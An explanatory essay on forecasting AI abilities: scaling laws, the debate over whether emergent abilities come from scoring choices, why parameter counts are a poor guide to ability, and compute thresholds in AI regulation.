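OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an early attempt to forecast both a model's loss and one of its abilities. To forecast the loss, OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is loss and C is training compute, to models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast closely matched the final loss.

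OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models with at most 1/1,000 of its compute. The score was the negative logarithm of a model's success rate on each problem, averaged over many problems, and it fell smoothly as compute rose. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty, and its forecasts were accurate for most groups, although GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest one. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, where a new ability would show up. Small models solve such problems so rarely that their success rate is hard to measure.

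The same report gives an example of a misleading trend. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of whether the gambler won. Among earlier models, the larger ones did worse on this test. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

### Three meanings of "emergent"

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They infer that nobody could have predicted such an ability simply by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. Arithmetic is one of their many examples. On one arithmetic test, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80% (*Large Language Models and Emergence*, 2025).

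Experts have also misjudged what larger models could do. In a test called Word in Context, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, did no better than guessing when given a single example. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or the way they had trained it. Google's PaLM, a much larger model without major changes in design, later did better than guessing.

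In public arguments, "emergent" has at least three meanings: *undesigned* (no engineer put the ability in), *sudden* (the ability is absent at one model size and strong at a slightly larger one) and *unforeseen*. An ability can have one of these properties without the others. Water freezes suddenly, but anyone with a thermometer can predict it. A share price can drift gradually to a level that nobody foresaw. Language models' ability to use grammar is undesigned, but it improves gradually and no longer surprises anyone.

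An argument can slide from one meaning to another:

1. Language models have emergent abilities.
2. Emergent abilities appear suddenly as models grow.
3. Nobody can foresee an ability that appears suddenly.
4. So larger models will have abilities that nobody can foresee.

If "emergent" means undesigned, Premise 1 is true of nearly everything a language model can do. If "emergent" means sudden, Premise 2 is true by definition. But the argument works only if the same meaning makes both premises true, and undesigned abilities often improve gradually. Premise 3 is not always true, as freezing water shows.

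Researchers also switch between meanings of "emergence". Wei and colleagues define it by comparing small and large models, then add that the tasks are also unpredictable because they are "not explicitly included in pre-training". *Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that other studies call an ability, such as legal reasoning, emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it.

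The best-known public example is a Google AI program's ability to translate Bengali. In April 2023, CBS's *60 Minutes* reported that the program had taught itself a foreign language it was never trained to know. James Manyika, a Google executive, said that after a small amount of prompting in Bengali it could translate all of Bengali. The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell then pointed out that Google's own description of PaLM, apparently the model in question, listed Bengali among the languages in its training text. Bengali made up only about 0.026% of that text, but with 780 billion tokens in total, that was roughly 200 million tokens of Bengali, enough to fill several hundred novels.

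Nobody designed the ability to translate Bengali, but the model had learned it from examples. The broadcast gave no evidence that the ability appeared suddenly. Showing that would have required scores from models of several sizes. The ability may well have surprised people at Google, but anyone who had checked the list of languages would have had reason to test for it.

### How scoring can create a jump

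Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many abilities seem to appear suddenly only because of how researchers score them. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

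| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

The chance of getting a single token right rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The chance of a fully correct answer hardly changes at first, then rises from 0.11 to 0.60 in the last step. A plot of only fully correct answers would therefore seem to show a new ability appearing, even though a count of wrong tokens would show steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the formula still gave curves with the same general shape as the published ones.

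Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.24 and a wrong one 0.26 scores zero on that question, but it gets full marks if the two probabilities swap. When this happens on many questions at around the same model size, the score jumps although the probabilities have barely changed.

A short test can also hide a weak ability. A model that solves one problem in 1,000 will most likely score zero on a test of 100 problems. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models many more arithmetic problems, even the smallest did better than chance. They had only four sizes to compare, and the largest had about 26 times as many parameters as the next. A gradual rise across that gap would still look like a jump, because no model fell in between.

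They then examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that others had identified there appeared under one of two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other gives full marks for choosing the right multiple-choice option. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probability a model gives each option and the correct probability (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

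An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, soon used this finding to reassure readers. It quoted the pause letter's phrase about emergent capabilities and said that "we can perhaps put that particular concern about AI to bed".

### Why the scoring argument does not settle the matter

The strict score, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, is often the one that matters. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person. If a cyberattack needs ten correct steps, the risk to potential victims depends on the chance that all ten succeed, which can rise sharply even while the model improves gradually at each step.

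A curve that looks smooth in hindsight may not have helped anyone predict when an ability would appear. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that strict scoring hides gradual progress. They measured the loss on six of their emergent tasks and found that it improved even among small models that scored close to chance. But they could not use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise. The jump in the table above is easy to predict because the answer has exactly ten tokens and a known formula relates them to the score. Nobody knows the equivalent formula for a task such as planning an experiment.

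Other researchers have found that some jumps remain when models are scored on a continuous scale. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and C-Eval, a similar exam in Chinese. Whether they measured accuracy, the probability the models gave to the right answer, or the Brier score, performance improved only once the loss fell below a certain threshold.

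*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes models trained to add numbers with several random seeds, which set the random choices made in training. The results fell into separate clusters depending on the seed, even under a continuous score. Two training runs that differ only in their seed can therefore produce one model with an ability and another without it, so a forecaster could at best give the odds that the ability will appear.

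*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of score explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them. It cites abrupt changes in continuous scores, and in models' internal representations, during single training runs. These changes differ from jumps between small and large models, but they also matter for safety, because a developer who checks a model halfway through training cannot assume that the finished model will have the same abilities.

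Even a real jump can be predictable. Once researchers know the loss at which an ability appears, they can use the scaling law to estimate how much compute a similar model will need to reach that loss. But they normally can't find the threshold without a model that has already passed it.

### How well researchers can forecast abilities

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined the results of an earlier study of 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. Some of the other 28 tasks showed sudden breakthroughs, but on others performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

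The 39% also depends on how the researchers trained and tested the models. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two teams had both studied, and gave three examples where the teams' trends differed. On a test of common sense, scores went up and down in one team's experiments but improved steadily in the other's. In one set of results, a reading test seemed to have no trend because the models were too similar to one another. Lourie and colleagues say their finding holds "under current practice" and that better methods might overcome the problem.

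Several methods from 2026 do better. Forecasting is especially hard when all the small models score close to zero, because then there is no trend to extend. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, solve this by giving the models hints, for example the first half of a worked solution. A small model that fails a problem on its own may solve it with this help. The researchers found that accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and that more help has much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, their formula is

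accuracy = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, the βs are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They fit it to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the value for a larger model.

Researchers used hinting and models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP to forecast how a model trained with a thousand times as much compute would score on a set of school mathematics problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score of 25.9%, whereas a standard scaling law fitted to the same models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several families of models and three tests, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. However, the larger models already existed, so the method was not tested on models yet to be built. It also requires a test and usually worked solutions,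 so it cannot reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

Forecasts also improve when they use more information than the average loss. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) used the probabilities a model gives to each step of an expert's solution. A model that cannot yet solve a problem may still give a high probability to the right next step. Rankings of 18 reasoning models based on such measures had an average correlation of 0.81 with their true rankings on difficult tests (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to forecast the rest of a training run from its first 20%. Its average error over 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula.

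In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied what scores developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. They used results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate, for each amount of compute, a boundary that 98% of models should score below. To test whether the boundary held over time, they fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of 98%.

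On difficult mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising. Newer models did better than older ones with the same amount of compute, so a forecast based only on scale would have been too low. The four stable results do not show that the boundary holds for larger models either, because Zhang and colleagues compared periods only within the range of compute that both periods covered.

In one respect, larger models are more predictable than small ones. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4 million to 268 million parameters with many combinations of training settings, such as the size of each step. The share of combinations that gave a loss close to the best achievable rose from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers could not reliably fit a scaling law when they tried only 16 combinations at each size, but they got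 an accurate one with 256.

Some of the unpredictability in earlier studies may therefore have come from poorly tuned small models rather than from growth itself. But the experiments measured loss, not abilities, and used models thousands of times smaller than today's largest. Small errors still add up when researchers extend the curve a long way.

### Steady progress and sudden consequences

Forecasts of AI progress have been mixed, and recently too low on the whole. The research group Epoch AI compared survey forecasts for 2025 with actual results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, forecasters expected 62% and the result was 82%. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AI models shocked mathematicians in July 2025 by solving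 five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. In March 2025 Todd had projected what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued, and his figures were also too low.

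These errors do not show that progress was impossible to foresee, because they were mostly in the same direction and forecasters can correct for a consistent bias. Todd suggests that what company leaders expected within six months usually happened within six to 18 months. However, that rule is based on a single 18-month period of fast progress, and anyone using it would make poor forecasts if progress stalled.

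In mathematics, the consequences of AI progress have changed quickly. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that leading models struggled with arithmetic in 2023, were roughly level with the world's best high-school students in mathematics competitions in 2025, and by 2026 were solving problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Noga Alon called "arguably the best known problem" in discrete geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic reported that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI also announced that an internal version of its Astra model had "solved ten major open problems".

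A run of results like this does not require a jump in the models' underlying abilities. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, all of which must be right. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the proof 0.6% of the time, but one that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete it 37% of the time. This is only a rough picture, because real systems can check and repair their work. Mathematicians had also built up a large stock of unsolved problems. If many of them were of similar difficulty, a steadily improving system would start to solve them at about the same time.

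### What is left of the public claim

Developers can forecast loss well, and they are getting better at forecasting scores on existing tests, so the claim that larger models gain abilities nobody can foresee is too strong. The claim also puts too much weight on scale. Models have improved at mathematics without more training compute, and people have found new abilities in existing models by prompting them differently. For example, Wei and colleagues report that large models solved more mathematical word problems when examples in the prompt led them to write out their reasoning.

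There is a better argument for a weaker conclusion:

1. Developers can forecast an ability only if someone has thought of it and found a way to measure progress towards it.
2. Some abilities improve irregularly or abruptly, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will.
3. A small improvement can be enough to make an ability useful, including for causing harm.
4. So before developers train a much stronger model, they cannot rule out that it will have dangerous abilities they have not prepared for.

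Someone who asks developers to test models during training and before release, and gives the original claim as the reason, has misstated their case, but this argument supports the same request. As with rare failures, however, being unable to rule something out is not evidence that it will happen.

The reassuring claim that emergence is a mirage has a similar problem, because people can use gradual improvement in models' underlying performance as a warning only if they measure it in time. For example, a developer might test each new model on a dangerous task with ten steps. If it records how many steps each model gets right, it can see scores rise long before any model completes the task, but if it records only complete successes, it may see only zeros until a model succeeds.

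## Does a model with more parameters have more ability?

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the best-known claim about it was that it would have 100 trillion parameters. The figure goes back at least to August 2021, when *Wired* quoted Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who had gathered it from talking to OpenAI. By early 2023, a picture circulating on social media showed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters as a small dot beside an enormous disc for GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed the figure that January. OpenAI has never published the true number. In the Epoch AI article *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Erdil (2024) estimates it at 1.8 trillion, which would make the rumour about 55 times too high.

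The picture impressed people because they took the size of the disc as a measure of ability. Many people still treat parameter count this way. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China's trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, wrote in the South China Morning Post that "Parameters serve as a primary measure of an AI's capabilities". In August 2026 a Chinese technology site published TMTPost's *10万亿参数大模型，注定要被关进笼子里* (roughly, "A ten-trillion-parameter model is bound to end up in a cage"). The article repeated a rumour that GPT-6 would have 10 trillion parameters and called that number very frightening.

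### Parameters and synapses

A hundred trillion is also a common estimate of the number of synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) in a human brain. Some people therefore expected GPT-4 to come close to human intelligence. The same comparison can also be used to reassure people, by arguing that a model with a trillion parameters is a hundred times too small to match a person.

Both versions assume that one parameter does about as much as one synapse. A parameter is one fixed number, while a synapse is a living junction whose strength can change within a fraction of a second and whose effect depends on timing and chemistry. A synapse might be equivalent to many parameters or to less than one, and nobody knows which. Even comparing two brains by count can be misleading. An African elephant has about three times as many nerve cells as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum,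 a region that helps to control movement.

On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew the opposite lesson from the same numbers. He said that chatbots with about a trillion connections knew far more than a person with 100 trillion, so he suspected that they had a better way of getting knowledge into those connections. But the chatbots were also trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so this comparison is not a fair test of the connections either. It does show that a system can outdo people at something with fewer parameters than a brain has synapses.

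### When only the size changes

Parameter count does affect ability. Developers sometimes train a family of models on the same text, in the same order, and change only the size. The larger models in such a family normally predict text better, as the scaling law describes, and usually do better on tests. A small model has to use the same few parameters for French grammar, chess openings and chemistry, and it tends not to retain whatever is rarest in the text.

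Larger models do worse on some tasks, as they did on a test of judging bets until GPT-4. Tan, Cui and colleagues (2026) argue in *Condensing Law of Security Information* that detecting cyberattacks is another such task. A model that has learned very well what normal input looks like may fill in what should have been there, as a fluent reader skips over a misprint, and so miss the sign of an attack. In one family of models trained on identical text, the internal numbers for attacked and normal inputs did become more alike as size increased. But the claim that detection works best at a medium size is based on the scores of only 12 models, which differ in many ways besides size.

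### The Chinchilla comparison

In practice, developers rarely change only the size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, whose scaling law was described earlier, used it to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and text. They relied on a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token during training, the model uses every parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Computing the gradients takes about four more operations per parameter.

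When DeepMind trained Chinchilla, its largest language model was Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. Training Gopher on 300 billion tokens took about 5.0 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and was trained on nearly five times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens), which took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations. Chinchilla did better on the great majority of tests, scoring about 67.5% on the MMLU exam compared with 60% for Gopher. It also beat a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia.

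According to the scaling law, Gopher's limited size added only 0.05 to its error, while its limited text added 0.25. DeepMind had been putting most of its resources into reducing the smaller source of error. For Chinchilla, these figures are 0.08 and 0.16, so its total error is about 0.06 lower than Gopher's. Chinchilla used 17% more compute, but this explains little of the difference, since using the extra compute to train Gopher on more text would have lowered its error by only about 0.01.

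The rule also shows how unlikely the rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter model was. With Chinchilla's design and its ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model of that size would have needed 2,000 trillion tokens and about two million times Chinchilla's compute.

### Two ways to count the same model

Gopher and Chinchilla use every parameter for every token. Many of the largest models now use only some of their parameters for each token, in a design called mixture of experts. As *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) explains, some layers of these models contain many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Such a model therefore has both a total parameter count and a smaller count of active parameters, the ones it uses for any one token.

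A model's total parameter count can be much larger than the number of parameters it uses for each token. The model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion, or less than 4%, are active. For each token, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (July 2026).

The compute rule uses only active parameters, because the others aren't used to process a given token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, trained on 17 trillion tokens of text. Using the total parameter count would overstate its training compute about 31-fold.

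| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large has the most total parameters but the fewest active ones, so "the biggest model" is unclear unless the speaker says whether they mean total or active parameters.

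### Learning from a larger model

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which they call distillation. In the simplest method, the small model learns from text the large one writes. In another, it learns from the probabilities the large model gives to possible next words. The training text "The doctor washed her hands" contains only one possible last word. The large model might give "hands" a probability of 0.7, "hair" 0.1 and "car" 0.02, so the small model learns about many words from a single example.

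Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of their leading models of 2024, from larger ones. Distillation does not always make good use of parameters. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) compared some compressed models with their larger originals and found that the compressed versions usually had less ability for their size. A distilled model may still be better than one of the same size trained without distillation.

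### More computation at the time of answering

A model can also do better on a hard question by writing out its working or making several attempts. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, so Trinity Large can write eight tokens with the computation Kimi K3 uses for one.

Suppose a small model solves a mathematics problem on 5% of its attempts, a model eight times its size solves it on 20%, and a computer can check the answers. With the compute the large model uses for six attempts, the small one can make 48. If the attempts are independent, the chance of solving the problem at least once is 91% for the small model and 74% for the large one.

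The advantage disappears if the small model hardly ever succeeds. If its success rate is one in 1,000, it has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 48 attempts. Erdil expects larger models to gain more as the budget for answering grows, because smaller ones may lose coherence over a long text or miss the complex patterns that hard problems require.

### How the sizes of leading models changed

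OpenAI's models grew from 117 million parameters in GPT-1 to 175 billion in GPT-3 and about 1.8 trillion in GPT-4. The trend then reversed. In December 2024, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion, although both were better than GPT-4.

The companies had not published these numbers, so Erdil inferred them from speed and price. GPT-4o produced 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier model, produced at most about 55 a second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. A smaller model is faster and cheaper to run, but prices also depend on profit margins and on how well the software uses the chips. Erdil warned that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

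One reason for the reversal was that far more people than expected wanted to use the models. By the rules above, training takes 6 operations per parameter for each token of training text, and answering takes 2 for each token of the answer. So once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on, answering has used as much computation as training. For a model like Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. A service that generated 1,000 tokens a day for each of 100 million users would reach that total in six weeks.

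A company in that position can save money by training a smaller model for longer than the Chinchilla calculation calls for. Meta kept its Llama model at 70 billion parameters from the second generation to the third, but raised the training text from 2 trillion tokens to about 15 trillion. Erdil also attributes the smaller sizes to distillation, the Chinchilla result itself, longer reasoning and training on text written by models. Altman had expected something like this. In April 2023, according to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, he compared the race for more parameters to the old race for faster processor clocks, which had come to a dead end.

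Erdil expected models to grow again, and gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4. Models whose sizes are public did grow again. Chang reports that Alibaba's models passed a trillion parameters in September 2025 and DeepSeek's in April 2026, and Kimi K3 followed in July with 2.8 trillion. For the closed American models, only statements and estimates are available. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026* reports that Musk told investors in November 2025 that Grok 5, which his company xAI was training, would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 3 or Grok 4.

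Some of this growth looks different if we count only active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token. Erdil named Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, as one of the two best open models of late 2024. Kimi K3 has 23 times as many parameters in total but uses fewer for each token.

Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up* reported in the spring of 2026 on a finding by the consultancy Omdia that the parameter counts of frontier models grew more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, but by only around 5% a year after that. In January 2021 Google described Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts model with about 1.6 trillion parameters. Five years later, DeepSeek's V4 Pro has about the same number. V4 Pro can hold a useful conversation and act as a programming agent, and Switch Transformer could not, so almost all the difference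 in ability between them must come from something other than the total parameter count.

### What improves without growth

Xiao and colleagues tried to measure how quickly developers were getting more ability out of each parameter. They first trained a series of small reference models and used them, together with well-known open models, to estimate how test scores depend on size. They could then take any model's score and ask how many parameters a reference model would need to match it:

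density = parameters the reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A model with 2 billion parameters that performs as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 3. Across 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. Xiao and colleagues call this trend the densing law. They give the example of a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 that matched one with 7 billion from September 2023.

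The rate is doubtful. The reference models had at most 0.8 billion parameters, so most of the comparisons extrapolate a curve well beyond that size. The calculation also assumes that the reference model is trained on a trillion tokens, so a developer who trains a small model on 15 trillion will get a higher density even with no improvement in method. The examples people give also often show much slower gains than the law predicts. One is that a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. That is a tenfold gain in three years, while doubling every 3.3 months would give nearly 2,000-fold. An even smaller model might also have matched the older one, but the gap is very wide.

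There is better evidence that ability per parameter has risen at all, though not for every ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the year a Taiwanese university of education was founded. A model cannot work out such a fact from others, so it has to store it. Choosing one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes 9 bits of information. Earlier research found that language models store roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so each such year takes up about two to five parameters, and better training methods cannot reduce that number much.

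Li compared knowledge scores with size for 93 open models, from 135 million parameters to 1.6 trillion. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points, and size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Among models of the same size, scores rose with release date by only 0.13 points a month, which is too little to distinguish from zero, while the densing law implied a rise of 1.29. By contrast, on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month.

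In mixture-of-experts models, recall followed total parameters more closely than active ones. That makes sense if the facts are spread over all the experts. Extra computation when answering improved recall by only 2.3 points on average, and not at all on the most obscure questions.

Parameter count is a fairly good measure of a model's ability to recall obscure facts, but a poor measure of its reasoning, which has improved quickly at every size. Even for facts, parameter count has limited practical importance, because a small model with a search engine can look up what it has not stored.

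### Guessing a model's size from its ability

People also make the reverse inference, that a very able model must be enormous. This inference is most likely to work with Li's questions, because they test the ability most closely tied to size. One can give the questions to a closed model and estimate its size as that of an open model that would get the same score.

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, and the figure spread on Twitter. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran the analysis and found two serious problems, the first of which was in the scoring. Models lost a point for a wrong answer but nothing for a refusal, so a model that guessed badly could score below zero on a group of questions. Li reported keeping these negative scores, but the code replaced them with zero. This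 raised the scores of small models, which guess a lot, and so flattened the line relating score to size. A flatter line reaches a score as high as GPT-5.5's only at a much larger size.

The second problem was that 131 of the 1,400 questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer. Many of these were about a researcher who shared a name with another. After correcting both problems, Sturgeon and Chan got an estimate of about 1.5 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5. They did not believe that figure either, and took the gap between the two estimates as a sign that the method was too sensitive to such choices.

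Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and code in about four days. Li also worked through the main scoring choices one by one. The estimate for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 trillion to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the choice. A later version of the paper drops the penalty for wrong answers, leaves out 89 ambiguous questions and gives ranges. The 90% range for GPT-5.5 is 1.5 trillion to 15.1 trillion, which includes both earlier estimates.

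The ranges are wide because a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in estimated size. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds only 16 points, a 5-point error in the score doubles or halves the estimate. When Li's method was applied to models of known size, 72% of its estimates were within a factor of two, but it estimated 18 billion parameters for a model with 109 billion and 490 billion for a model with 70 billion.

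A model's tendency to refuse can also distort the estimate. Without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated to have about 1.3 trillion parameters and Opus 4.8 to have 236 billion. Taken literally, these estimates would mean that Anthropic made its model more than 80% smaller in two releases. Li attributes the drop to Opus 4.8 declining to answer much more often, which scores the same as not knowing.

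Estimates from price and speed don't settle how large these models are. Li's first version put GPT-4o at 720 billion parameters, more than three times Erdil's estimate. Li's ranges are also too wide to test Erdil's forecast that the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, since the range for GPT-5 runs from about 0.6 trillion to 6.3 trillion. An impressive proof or program is an even rougher guide to a model's size than recall is.

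### Which arguments survive without the parameter count

Many people who warn about AI risk assume that developers will keep adding parameters, that more parameters mean more ability, and that more able systems can do more harm. The second assumption is false as a general rule. It is true that ability has risen with the total resources and methods developers use, including training compute, text, distillation and computation at the time of answering. This is a misstating error, and correcting it makes the warning harder to dismiss, because the warning then applies even if models stop growing. The corrected warning is about what future models will be able to do, not what they will tend to do.

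A parameter count is less useful as a reason to fear one particular model. If OpenAI did build a model with 10 trillion parameters, it would be expensive to run, which would suggest that the company expected a lot from it. That is some evidence of ability, but weaker than a few test results. The count alone doesn't show how many parameters are active, how much text the model learned from or how long it is allowed to work on an answer.

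Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, so comparing a model's parameters with the brain's synapses does not support the alarming claim that models will reach human ability at 100 trillion parameters, or the reassuring claim that they cannot reach it sooner.

It also doesn't follow that progress has stopped if models have stopped growing. In 2024 leading models became both smaller and better. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, reports that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, and that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold each year. If Omdia's figure of 5% annual growth in parameters is roughly right, most of that compute has gone into something other than size. Showing that progress was about to stop would require evidence that compute, data and methods had all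 stalled.

A small model usually knows less and can do less than a larger one released by the same developer in the same month. This makes it less dangerous than the larger model, but not necessarily harmless. A small model may have learned from a large one, it can make many attempts at a task, and people can run it on their own computers, where no company sees what they ask. Newer models can also be more dangerous than older ones of the same size. A policy of ignoring every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters would have exempted quite weak systems in 2023, but by 2026 it would have exempted models that match some of the much larger ones from 2023.

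## Is training compute a sound basis for deciding which models to regulate?

Laws that single out the most advanced AI models mostly identify them by training compute, not parameter count. Critics say such laws confuse scale with danger. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made this objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, mainly that they publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which helps reconcile the two decisions.

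### What the laws say

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rule. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Nobody can observe this directly, so the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

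The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25, or of learning that it will. In the notification, it can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, which the Commission then accepts or rejects. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists some of the criteria it may consider, including the number of parameters, test results and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to models below the figure that may pose systemic risk.

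Developers of the models in this group must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. The Commission can restrict access to a model and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

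In the United States, an executive order from President Biden required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. States have since passed their own laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers those of California, New York and Illinois, which deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. California counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, and its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

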